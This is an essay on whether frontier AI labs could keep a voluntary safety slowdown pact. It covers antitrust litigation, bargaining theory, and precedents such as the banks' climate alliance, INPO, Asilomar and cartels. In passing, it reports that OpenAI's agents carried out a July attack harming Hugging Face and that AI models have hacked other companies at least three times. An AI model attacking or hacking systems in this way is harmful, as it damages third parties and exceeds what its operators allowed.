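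The plaintiffs' main evidence is the other chiefs' public endorsement of the essay on 12 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the coordination back to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs wrote of the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer says it "could kill us all". They also accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask Congress for an exemption. But they object, on the same reasoning as the engineers' case, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

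Proving an agreement will be harder. The essay named no speed, and the other chiefs did not all endorse the same thing. Their shared enthusiasm may show only that they all wanted an agreement. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and courts disagree about how much is enough. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two cases about hotels that used the same pricing software. In July 2026 an appeals court revived the claims against casinos in Atlantic City, partly because the casinos allegedly knew that their competitors were giving the software non-public data. A year earlier, the appeals court that covers California had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas.

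The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed consumers' claim that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers face the same difficulty, especially as METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. They would have to prove that the pact had slowed the firms down. If it had, and this made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5 per cent less to each of 10 million people, they would lose $120 million a year, or $360 million after tripling. The damages its members owed would therefore grow the more the pact slowed them down.

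By late November the court had made only procedural rulings and had not decided whether there had been an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). But even an unproven claim can make companies wary of joining a pact. American officials had already put antitrust pressure on the banks' climate alliance.

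### Does a pact need a waiver?

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting to build confidence in the industry's safety. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 17 September Woodward offered a meeting to any frontier lab that was worried about the law, but none had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, however, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a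 coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than permission to hold conversations.

Competition officials from both parties have been unreceptive to an antitrust exemption for AI firms. Ferguson's complaint about a moat was about combining regulation with such an exemption. His predecessor at the FTC, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, and that companies can make their products safe without coordinating.

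Khan's argument answers part of the labs' case, because if victims could recover their losses from a careless lab, the lab would have a reason to be careful whatever its rivals did. That incentive is weaker if the harm is greater than the lab could pay for. Kanter's claim that companies need not coordinate is weaker than Khan's argument, because a lab that takes time to make its product safe may lose customers to one that doesn't. Neither Kanter nor Woodward has said that labs could legally agree on how fast to go.

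The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. One panellist warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies or courts could balance safety against competition. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the panel and quotes its members anonymously, so their opinions, though informed, can't be taken as representative of the profession.

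Guidance would probably be enough for shared warnings and common tests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But if the labs agreed on how fast to develop AI, subscribers and state governments could still sue them despite the guidance. The labs would need protection by statute, which Congress may not provide. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, according to Business Standard's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal* (2026).

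Labs can lawfully lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover joint appeals to government. A court could also impose a slowdown. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a California judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*). If the nonprofits won, the companies would hold back because of a court order, and subscribers would have no agreement to sue over.

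## Do the richest members hold a safety pact together or break it?

A voluntary pact lasts only as long as its members prefer staying to leaving, whereas a court order would bind every company it named, even those that didn't want to slow down. Losing the richest member usually harms the others more than losing anyone else would.

Olson thought the richest member of a group would contribute the most. The largest member receives the biggest share of any public good, so it may gain enough to provide the good alone, and the smaller members then have little reason to contribute. He called this the exploitation of the great by the small. Bargaining theory supports the opposite conclusion. The richest member often has the best outside option, which is what a party can get by leaving an agreement or never joining it, so it loses the least by leaving and can demand the most for staying.

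The four-firm example shows how either could be right. Each firm lost 4 by holding back, and every firm, including itself, gained 3. Suppose one firm has twice as much to lose in a disaster, so it gains 6 whenever any firm holds back. That firm now comes out 2 ahead by holding back even if nobody else does, and the other three can free-ride. But a firm with twice as much to lose may also have twice as many sales to give up. If it loses 8 by holding back, it ends up 2 worse off by doing so alone. Olson's argument works only if the firm gains more from holding back than it gives up, and both amounts tend to be higher for a large firm.

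### What would keep the richest firm in?

Suppose a pact is worth 10 to each of three firms. If they left, the two smaller firms would get 6 each, while the third, which is much richer, would get 13. The smaller firms each gain 4 from the pact, but the third loses 3 by staying, so it leaves unless the others pay it at least 3. If they pay 1.5 each, they end up with 8.5 each, the third gets 13, and no firm gains by leaving. The third firm might hold out for more, up to the 8 that the other two together gain from the pact.

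If the third firm's outside option were 19, it would need a payment of 9 to stay, but the other two would leave rather than pay more than 8 between them. Payments can hold a pact together only if the pact is worth at least as much in total as the members' outside options. This pact is worth 30, and the outside options total 25 in the first case and 31 in the second.

The two smaller firms would pay less to keep the richest member if the pact could survive without it. If they could carry on alone and still get 8 each, they would pay at most 4 to keep the third firm, and it would leave if it could get more than 14 outside the pact.

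Competition law makes cash payments between rival labs risky, so any concession would probably take another form, such as a looser limit for the richest firm. But a looser limit would weaken the restraint that the other members joined to get.

### Rich and poor players with a shared risk

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested how unequal wealth affects this kind of bargain. They put 240 students at a German university into groups of six. Each player had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the group had a 50 per cent chance of losing all its remaining money.

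A computer made everybody's choices for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from every player. In the rest it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so when players began choosing for themselves, three poor players had €28 each and three rich players had €40 each. Every group's fund held €36 after round three. In half the groups of each type, players could also announce how much they planned to give, once before they began choosing and again after round seven, and they all knew these announcements were not binding.

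| Groups that reached the target | Equal wealth | Unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Without announcements | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, the drop from five successes to two could easily be chance. The evidence that announcements help is a little stronger, since 13 of 20 groups succeeded with them and 7 of 20 without, but this difference is also not statistically significant by the usual standard. Players mostly did what they had announced. In the last three rounds, the unequal groups gave an average of €31.8 after announcing €32.6.

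In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich chose to give about €20 and the poor about €8, so both contributed about €20 in total once the money the computer had taken is included. In failing groups, the rich chose to give about €13 and the poor about €6. Those groups missed the target by an average of €27, and lower giving by the rich accounts for about four-fifths of that shortfall.

Failure may have caused part of the difference, since it makes sense to stop giving once the target is out of reach. But it can't explain the gap in the first free round, when rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that later failed. Early generosity by the rich may have reassured the poor, although Tavoni and colleagues did not vary it experimentally.

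The successful groups left the poor better off than bargaining theory would suggest. If everyone had given €2 in each free round, a rich player would have finished with €26 and a poor player with €14. The poor had no financial reason to accept this split, because they could expect the same €14 if nobody gave anything. Sharing the gain from cooperation equally would have left each rich player with €23 and each poor player with €17. Instead, everyone finished with about €20, which is what a rich player could expect if nobody gave, so the rich let the poor take almost the entire gain. The rich players may have been readier to share than a company that regards its wealth as earned, because a computer had just made them rich at the others' expense.

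Another team used the same target but gave players two sums, one to spend and one they would lose with 90 per cent probability if the group fell short. Rich players had €40 to spend and €60 at risk, and poor players had half as much of each. Every all-rich group reached the target, but no all-poor group did, since reaching it would have taken every euro the players had to spend. About 60 per cent of mixed groups succeeded. In these, the rich gave more than the poor, but no more than rich players gave in all-rich groups, so they weren't making up for what the poor could not afford.

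The researchers then added an interim target. A group that had not collected €60 by the end of round five faced a 20 per cent chance, in every later round, of losing a tenth of its money. Rich players in mixed groups began to give more than those in all-rich groups, and they gave most where the poor gave least. Nearly every mixed group met the interim target, but only two-thirds met the final one, hardly more than without the interim target. A near deadline may therefore persuade rich members to make up for what others don't give for a while, without ensuring that the agreement meets its final goal.

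Rich members can also pay poorer ones to contribute. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions*, found that such payments led poor countries to cut emissions further and raised overall welfare, without binding enforcement. In the three-firm example the money goes to the richest firm instead, but in both cases it has to reach the members who would otherwise gain too little from taking part.

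### How the banks' climate alliance lost its largest members

The players in these experiments could stop contributing, but they couldn't leave their group or escape the shared risk. Banks could quit the Net-Zero Banking Alliance at any time, and the largest American members quit.

Banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations. Members had to plan how to bring their operations and portfolios to net-zero emissions, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025)). It faced the same difficulty as a safety pact, because a bank that refuses to finance an oil field may lose the business to a rival,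 while everyone shares the benefit of a more stable climate.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in early December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas drilling. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed within four weeks, and JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, left in early January 2025. Banks in Canada and other countries then left too (ESG Dive, 2025). A sister group for asset managers also suspended its activities in 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had left it.

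Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership of the net-zero banking alliance broke antitrust law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Resigning was an easy way for a bank to reduce its risk of a lawsuit or an investigation.

The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. Earlier in 2025 it dropped the requirement to align portfolios with a limit of 1.5°C of warming and gave banks more freedom to adjust their targets, but members kept leaving (Singapore Law Watch). In August it paused its work while members voted on whether to abolish membership. They voted to do so, and the alliance announced on 3 October that it was closing immediately, although banks can still use its guidance.

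The exits only partly fit bargaining theory. Rich members left early, and a looser limit couldn't save the pact, as the theory predicts. But wealth does not explain the order of the exits very well, since HSBC and Barclays, two of Europe's largest banks, stayed until the summer of 2025. The first banks to leave were the ones most exposed to American politics. Their outside options had not necessarily improved, but staying had become worse for them. In the three-firm example, a political penalty of 5 on the richest firm alone would raise the payment needed to keep it in the pact from 3 to 8, which is everything the other two gain from the pact.

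The banks had probably not sacrificed enough to explain the alliance's collapse. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), published less than three weeks after the alliance closed, reports that no bank it assessed had committed to end all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity. It also reports that 61 per cent had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. Some of the banks may have weakened their policies as the alliance collapsed. But if membership had never required much, the collapse is more worrying for AI labs, because a pact to slow development would require much more and faces an administration that already opposes it.

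### Advertising profits and investors' money

Google and Meta can fund AI development from their advertising businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI revenue and new investment. This affects how long each company can wait for the benefits of a pact.

In the repeated game between two labs, labs with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain restraint even when cheating stayed hidden for six periods. If a lab also had a one-in-ten chance of running out of money in each period, its effective discount factor would fall to 0.81, and it could sustain restraint only if cheating stayed hidden for no more than three periods. Steady income from elsewhere therefore makes a lab a more reliable partner. But it also lets the lab survive a race that might bankrupt its rivals, so their threat to resume racing deters it less.

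Firms that depend on investors also have reasons both to keep a safety pact and to break it. A joint slowdown could spare them some of the cost of a race, but investors who expected rapid growth may not want to fund a company that has just promised to slow down.

In September, Google's Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's proposal, but Meta's Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Two firms are too few to test a theory, but advertising money clearly doesn't determine whether a firm supports a pact. Their positions in the race may matter more. Meta's recent models have fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), and a pact that slowed every firm equally would keep Meta behind. Meta would have more reason to join a pact that let the firms at the back catch up before they slowed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile.

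Meta is also building a business that could improve its outside option. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Meta plans to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity over the next decade and has considered selling some of it to other customers. Selling capacity could also make restraint cheaper, since Meta could rent out chips that a pact stopped it from using. But if a firm outside the pact rented them to train a competing model, the pact would achieve little.

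### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

Zuckerberg wrote in a post on X on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to go at the pace that safe training requires, and can take its own steps to do so (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)). He pointed out that Meta had held back Muse, its AI agent, for several months to make it safer and more secure, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

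Mark Zuckerberg expects competition to reward caution. He argues that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so products will increasingly be distinguished by trust and alignment, meaning that a system does what its users intend. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*. Companies also face liability if their systems cause harm. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators and wants more of them, from a wider range of backgrounds. He also urged labs to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, a commitment he says Meta has already made.

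Zuckerberg thinks a firm benefits from being careful whatever its rivals do, so he was denying that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, not arguing against safety work. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued similarly the same day that a company should pause if its product isn't going to be safe, and that market forces make new laws unnecessary. Even Altman, who had endorsed Amodei's call three days earlier, said at the same conference that labs should be able to improve their models safely on their own (The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI*).

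Zuckerberg's argument works best for harm to a firm's own customers. The July attack harmed Hugging Face, and someone choosing between two chatbots has little reason to pay more to protect a company they have never dealt with. Liability could cover some of this harm, but it should influence rich firms most, because Meta could pay enormous damages while a lab close to bankruptcy has little left to lose. So Zuckerberg may be right about Meta's incentives but not about every lab's.

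The Muse delay is evidence that a firm can hold back without a pact. But Meta postponed a product release, and it may not have slowed the training of its next model. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had already questioned Meta's confidence that it could control advanced AI. He noted that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times (Fortune (2026)).

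These incentives don't solve a problem that Zuckerberg had described in his August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he wrote, any lab that does not give them substantial computing power to do so "will inherently fall behind". Labs therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, unless the danger is great enough to make a lab hold back alone. He proposes that Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. Only very rich companies could do this, and they would still be racing each other.

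He did leave room for joint action. If a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour, he wrote, "we should coordinate and adjust appropriately". But the signs might come only after labs had gone far beyond what safety work could handle. By then, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the labs might no longer think it worthwhile to wait.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to outsiders?

An outsider is a competitor that never joined the pact and gains when its members slow down. Developers of open-weight models are especially hard to restrain. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models that can run on a laptop, and said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall every copy, and users can remove the safeguards, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns. A pact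 might slow the next model, but copies of those already released would remain available.

Zuckerberg thinks openness makes people safer, because defenders get the same tools as attackers and no single institution controls the most powerful systems. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This is a good objection to the kind of restraint Musk endorsed, in which labs delay releases but continue research. It is a weaker objection to a limit on training, which would also apply to unreleased models.

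His objection about China is more general. He calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and warns that a policy that delays American releases by even a month could put the country's leadership at risk. But he accepts in the same essay that taking longer to deal with new risks might be safer if American labs were more than a few months ahead, so the disagreement depends partly on the size of the lead.

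In May, Anthropic estimated America's lead at "at least several months" but stressed that such estimates are uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that America has ten times as much computing power and that this corresponds to a lead of one to two years. Anthropic's estimate is instead based on comparing the models themselves. Anthropic says that Chinese labs stay close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The smaller figure is therefore the safer basis for a pact.

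How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leaders slow down. If American labs paused completely and Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-month lead would be gone in six months. If the American labs slowed by a quarter instead, they would lose a quarter of a month of their lead each month, so the lead would last two years. If half of the Chinese labs' progress came from copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last four years. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how much of the progress comes from copying, but they show why an objection to a pause may not apply to a modest slowdown.

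Astral Codex Ten replies that safety rules would cost too little to affect the race. It estimates that they would add only 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. This is persuasive for the rules it considers, such as testing models and publishing safety policies, but a pact to slow development would reduce that advantage far more. Its more relevant argument is that letting China buy advanced American chips could cut the advantage to about twofold, so anyone who opposes a slowdown because of China should worry even more about chip sales. Zuckerberg is consistent on this, as he wants the export controls on chips to continue.

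China may not be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. The article also describes how American firms have used fear of China to resist regulation. In 2018, for example, Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave the United States behind.

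A self-interested firm's argument can still be true, and the heads of several Chinese labs say they do want to build AGI. Even an outsider without that ambition can weaken a pact just by offering customers a model that is nearly as good while the members wait.

Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the threat, arguing that a large lead makes caution possible, because a close race would push labs to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks that tighter chip controls and less copying might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Their labs could then slow by a quarter for at least four years, even if Chinese labs did not slow at all. But a lab can always decide that the lead isn't yet big enough, and Anthropic's own promise to delay only when it is ahead would allow that.

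Export controls on chips would not restrain an American company outside the pact. Meta is behind the leading labs, but it can buy advanced chips freely and has the money to do so. Its August essay gives some idea of what might persuade it to join. Zuckerberg wants fewer restrictions on training data, which only the government could grant, and more freedom to train models on other models' output. His rivals could let Meta train on their models' output in exchange for its restraint, but they would give up part of their lead to keep the pact together.

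## What made voluntary restraint last in other industries?

The banks' climate alliance, whose members could leave whenever they liked, lasted four and a half years. American nuclear operators began inspecting each other's plants after an accident in 1979 and still do. Other joint restraints have lasted from a few months to a century. How long they last depends largely on who can see cheating, how much the cheater loses by it, how easily newcomers can enter the field and whether a government backs the arrangement.

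### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

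Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not say how much a company had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose its own target and could comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress every year. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for this when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

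American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox didn't have to rely on the companies' grades. They examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong, as Olson would have predicted, since they had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were also more likely to belong. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have acted as a "smoke screen" that made careless firms look careful and so relieved them of outside pressure.

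The evidence that membership made firms worse is not strong. When King and Lenox controlled for the fixed characteristics of each firm or plant, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that method uses only firms that joined or left after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more thoroughly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before it. So the study gives little reason to think that Responsible Care reduced its members' emissions.

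The association later made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other chemical companies, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. According to Quality Digest, certifiers had to confirm that a company met one of two management-system standards. This may explain the result, because a company can have an excellent management system and still have undemanding targets.

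The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, is more positive. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39 per cent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, though, this figure doesn't show how much of the fall the programme caused.

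The White House accord on AI has the same weakness as the chemical codes. An auditor could confirm that a lab had all four layers of control even if the lab was still racing its competitors.

### Nuclear operators that inspected each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the nuclear industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's teams inspect each plant and include staff from other operators, who know where to look for problems.

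INPO keeps its reports confidential, but according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, it can take its concerns to a company's board, its ratings affect insurance premiums and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but it came out of a review by senior executives with more authority. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry among its strengths, in slides for CISAC, a Stanford research centre.

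Insurance makes it expensive for nuclear operators to leave INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators share the cost of a major accident at any American plant, so each has a financial interest in how well the others run theirs. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The banks that left the climate alliance had no comparable financial reason to stay.

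In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the standard account of INPO and called its success surprising. The title refers to the operators' shared fate. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. Fewer companies were involved, regulation had reduced competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could punish an operator that ignored its peers. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. An operator could therefore be frank with INPO's inspectors as long as it fixed what they found.

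Some people thought the regulator was less formidable. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. It also quotes a warning that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50 per cent. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence that INPO worked than it seems, because even if the risk had stayed at that level, the country would have had about a 35 per cent chance of avoiding a severe accident in the thirty years since the report.

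INPO has at least lasted. It helped the NRC prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's latest submission under an international nuclear safety treaty. In 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling, which its co-chairman said would be in addition to strong federal oversight. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) likewise concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

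### Biologists who stopped for seven months

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Their usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread resistance to antibiotics or genes that cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The committee also called for an international conference early in 1975 to decide what should happen next.

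Everyone observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, though many scientists protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No law required them to comply, but the National Institutes of Health funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money from anyone who behaved recklessly.

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a profession in which cheating would have been hard to hide. (He directed the NIH for part of this period, so he was not a neutral observer.) The leading researchers met constantly, and Berg could invite most of them to one conference of about 150 people. They competed hard to be first with a discovery, but they had to publish the evidence to get the credit. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to either announce the breach or keep the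 result secret, and secrecy would have removed most of the reason for doing the experiment.

The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and support for it was already weakening. James Watson, who had helped launch it, called for its end during the February 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. The participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five, including Watson, opposed the final statement, which left some experiments off limits. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

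The NIH's 1976 guidelines lasted longer than the moratorium because they let most scientists get back to work. They matched precautions to risk, from ordinary good practice for the safest experiments to airlocks and showers for the most dangerous. Fredrickson reports no substantial relaxation until the end of 1978, by which time experience was beginning to show that the dangers were small.

The biologists also reached their agreement before most of them had money at stake. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were seeking a patent on the basic technique, which eventually earned the two universities and the inventors about $255 million. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), someone who knew about the patent said nothing at Asilomar because the news would probably have derailed the meeting. *Asilomar,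 Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) also describes tension between safety concerns and commercial ambitions in the field. A company with private investors would have had more to gain from continuing its work, and less reason to fear the NIH.

### How long cartels last, and what ends them

Cartels are also agreements on restraint, although their members restrict output to raise their profits. Economists have studied hundreds of cartels, which makes them the best source of figures on how long rivals can cooperate.

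In the standard model of a cartel, a firm that undercuts its partners takes the whole market for one period, after which the cartel collapses and nobody makes a profit. Suppose *n* equal firms share a cartel profit of 1 per period. Keeping to the agreement is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) to each firm, where δ is the discount factor, and cheating is worth 1. Keeping to the agreement is therefore worthwhile only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. The threshold rises because each extra member reduces every firm's share of the cartel profit but not the profit from cheating.

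The review *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year, others lasted between five and ten, and some survived for decades. In the statistical samples, legal Japanese export cartels with active government support had the longest average duration, ten years. These figures may not represent all cartels, since researchers can study only those that prosecutors caught or that left records behind.

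Levenstein and Suslow looked at detailed case studies of 50 cartels in 19 industries and found that cheating ended fewer than 10 per cent of the cartels, although economists used to assume that secret cheating was what destroyed them. New competitors ended just over a third, and about a quarter failed because members could not agree on how to share the gains as conditions changed. In four of the statistical samples, "cheating and disagreement" account for between 24 and 59 per cent of failures, but this category combines secret cheating with open quarrels over market shares, so it does not really contradict the case studies.

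The more successful cartels put a lot of effort into measurement. Some sold everything through a single agency, which left members no chance to undercut each other. Others sent sales figures to an outside firm, which returned only the totals. Members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s compared their sales at the end of each year, and a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. These cartels seldom used punishments as severe as the grim trigger. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that a price war is rarely a sign of a cartel's success.

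Firms outside an agreement were harder to control. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but their agreements collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy for others to start making salt. Cartels may even encourage entry by neglecting innovations that a newcomer can exploit.

A safety pact might do worse than these averages because its members would give up revenue, whereas cartel members profit from the start. But a lawful safety pact could monitor its members openly, which illegal cartels couldn't do because they had to hide from the authorities.

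### How frontier AI compares

| Arrangement | Who could see cheating? | What did it cost the cheater? | Could newcomers enter easily? | Did a government stand behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Emissions were public, but the codes set no level | Embarrassment among peers | Many firms were already outside | Not behind the codes |
| INPO | Inspectors from other plants | Bad grades, higher premiums, possible shutdown | No | Yes, the NRC |
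| DNA moratorium | Other scientists, on publication | Reputation and perhaps funding | Yes, but most needed NIH money | Yes, as the main funder |
| Cartels | Members, if they shared sales data | Compensation or a price war | It varied, and entry was a common cause of failure | Rarely |
| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Embedded evaluators, in part | Mainly bad publicity | Hard at the frontier, easier just behind it | No |

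Frontier AI has some of the features that helped these arrangements last. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and the cost of chips and data centres keeps most newcomers out. The barrier is lower just behind the frontier, where a developer can train on the outputs of better models or start from an open-weight model. A cartel would worry about such competitors, because customers may not pay more for a slightly better model.

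The labs also partly share a reputation. OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack, but the nonprofits seeking to halt new models sued five companies. This gives careful labs a reason to worry about careless ones, as Bhopal did for chemical firms. King and Lenox warn that an industry can protect its reputation by improving public perception instead of reducing harm. INPO's members had a stronger reason to cooperate because they would also share the financial cost of an accident.

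The most obvious difference is that AI labs' conduct is harder to see. A biologist had to publish to benefit from a forbidden experiment, and a cartel member had to find customers for its extra output. A lab can profit from a secret model by using it internally. King and Lenox could measure every chemical plant against similar ones, but nobody outside the labs has comparable figures for how fast each lab is developing new models.

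AI also changes much faster than reactors or salt works. An experienced engineer can visit another company's reactor and recognise bad practice, but a limit on AI training might be out of date within months as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. The labs would have to renegotiate the limit each time, and many cartels failed when they tried to renegotiate. Any joint standard would need a routine for revising it, much as sugar refiners in one American cartel met weekly to settle questions their agreement had left open.

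The United States has no AI equivalent of the NRC with the power to license frontier models and shut them down. METR can criticise a lab in public, but it has no regulator to refer an uncooperative lab to, as INPO had. The NIH's example suggests that a funder could supply some of this pressure. Investors, cloud companies or insurers might do so by making independent inspection a condition of doing business. However, many of them would profit from a lab's success, and a firm as rich as Google or Meta could manage without them.

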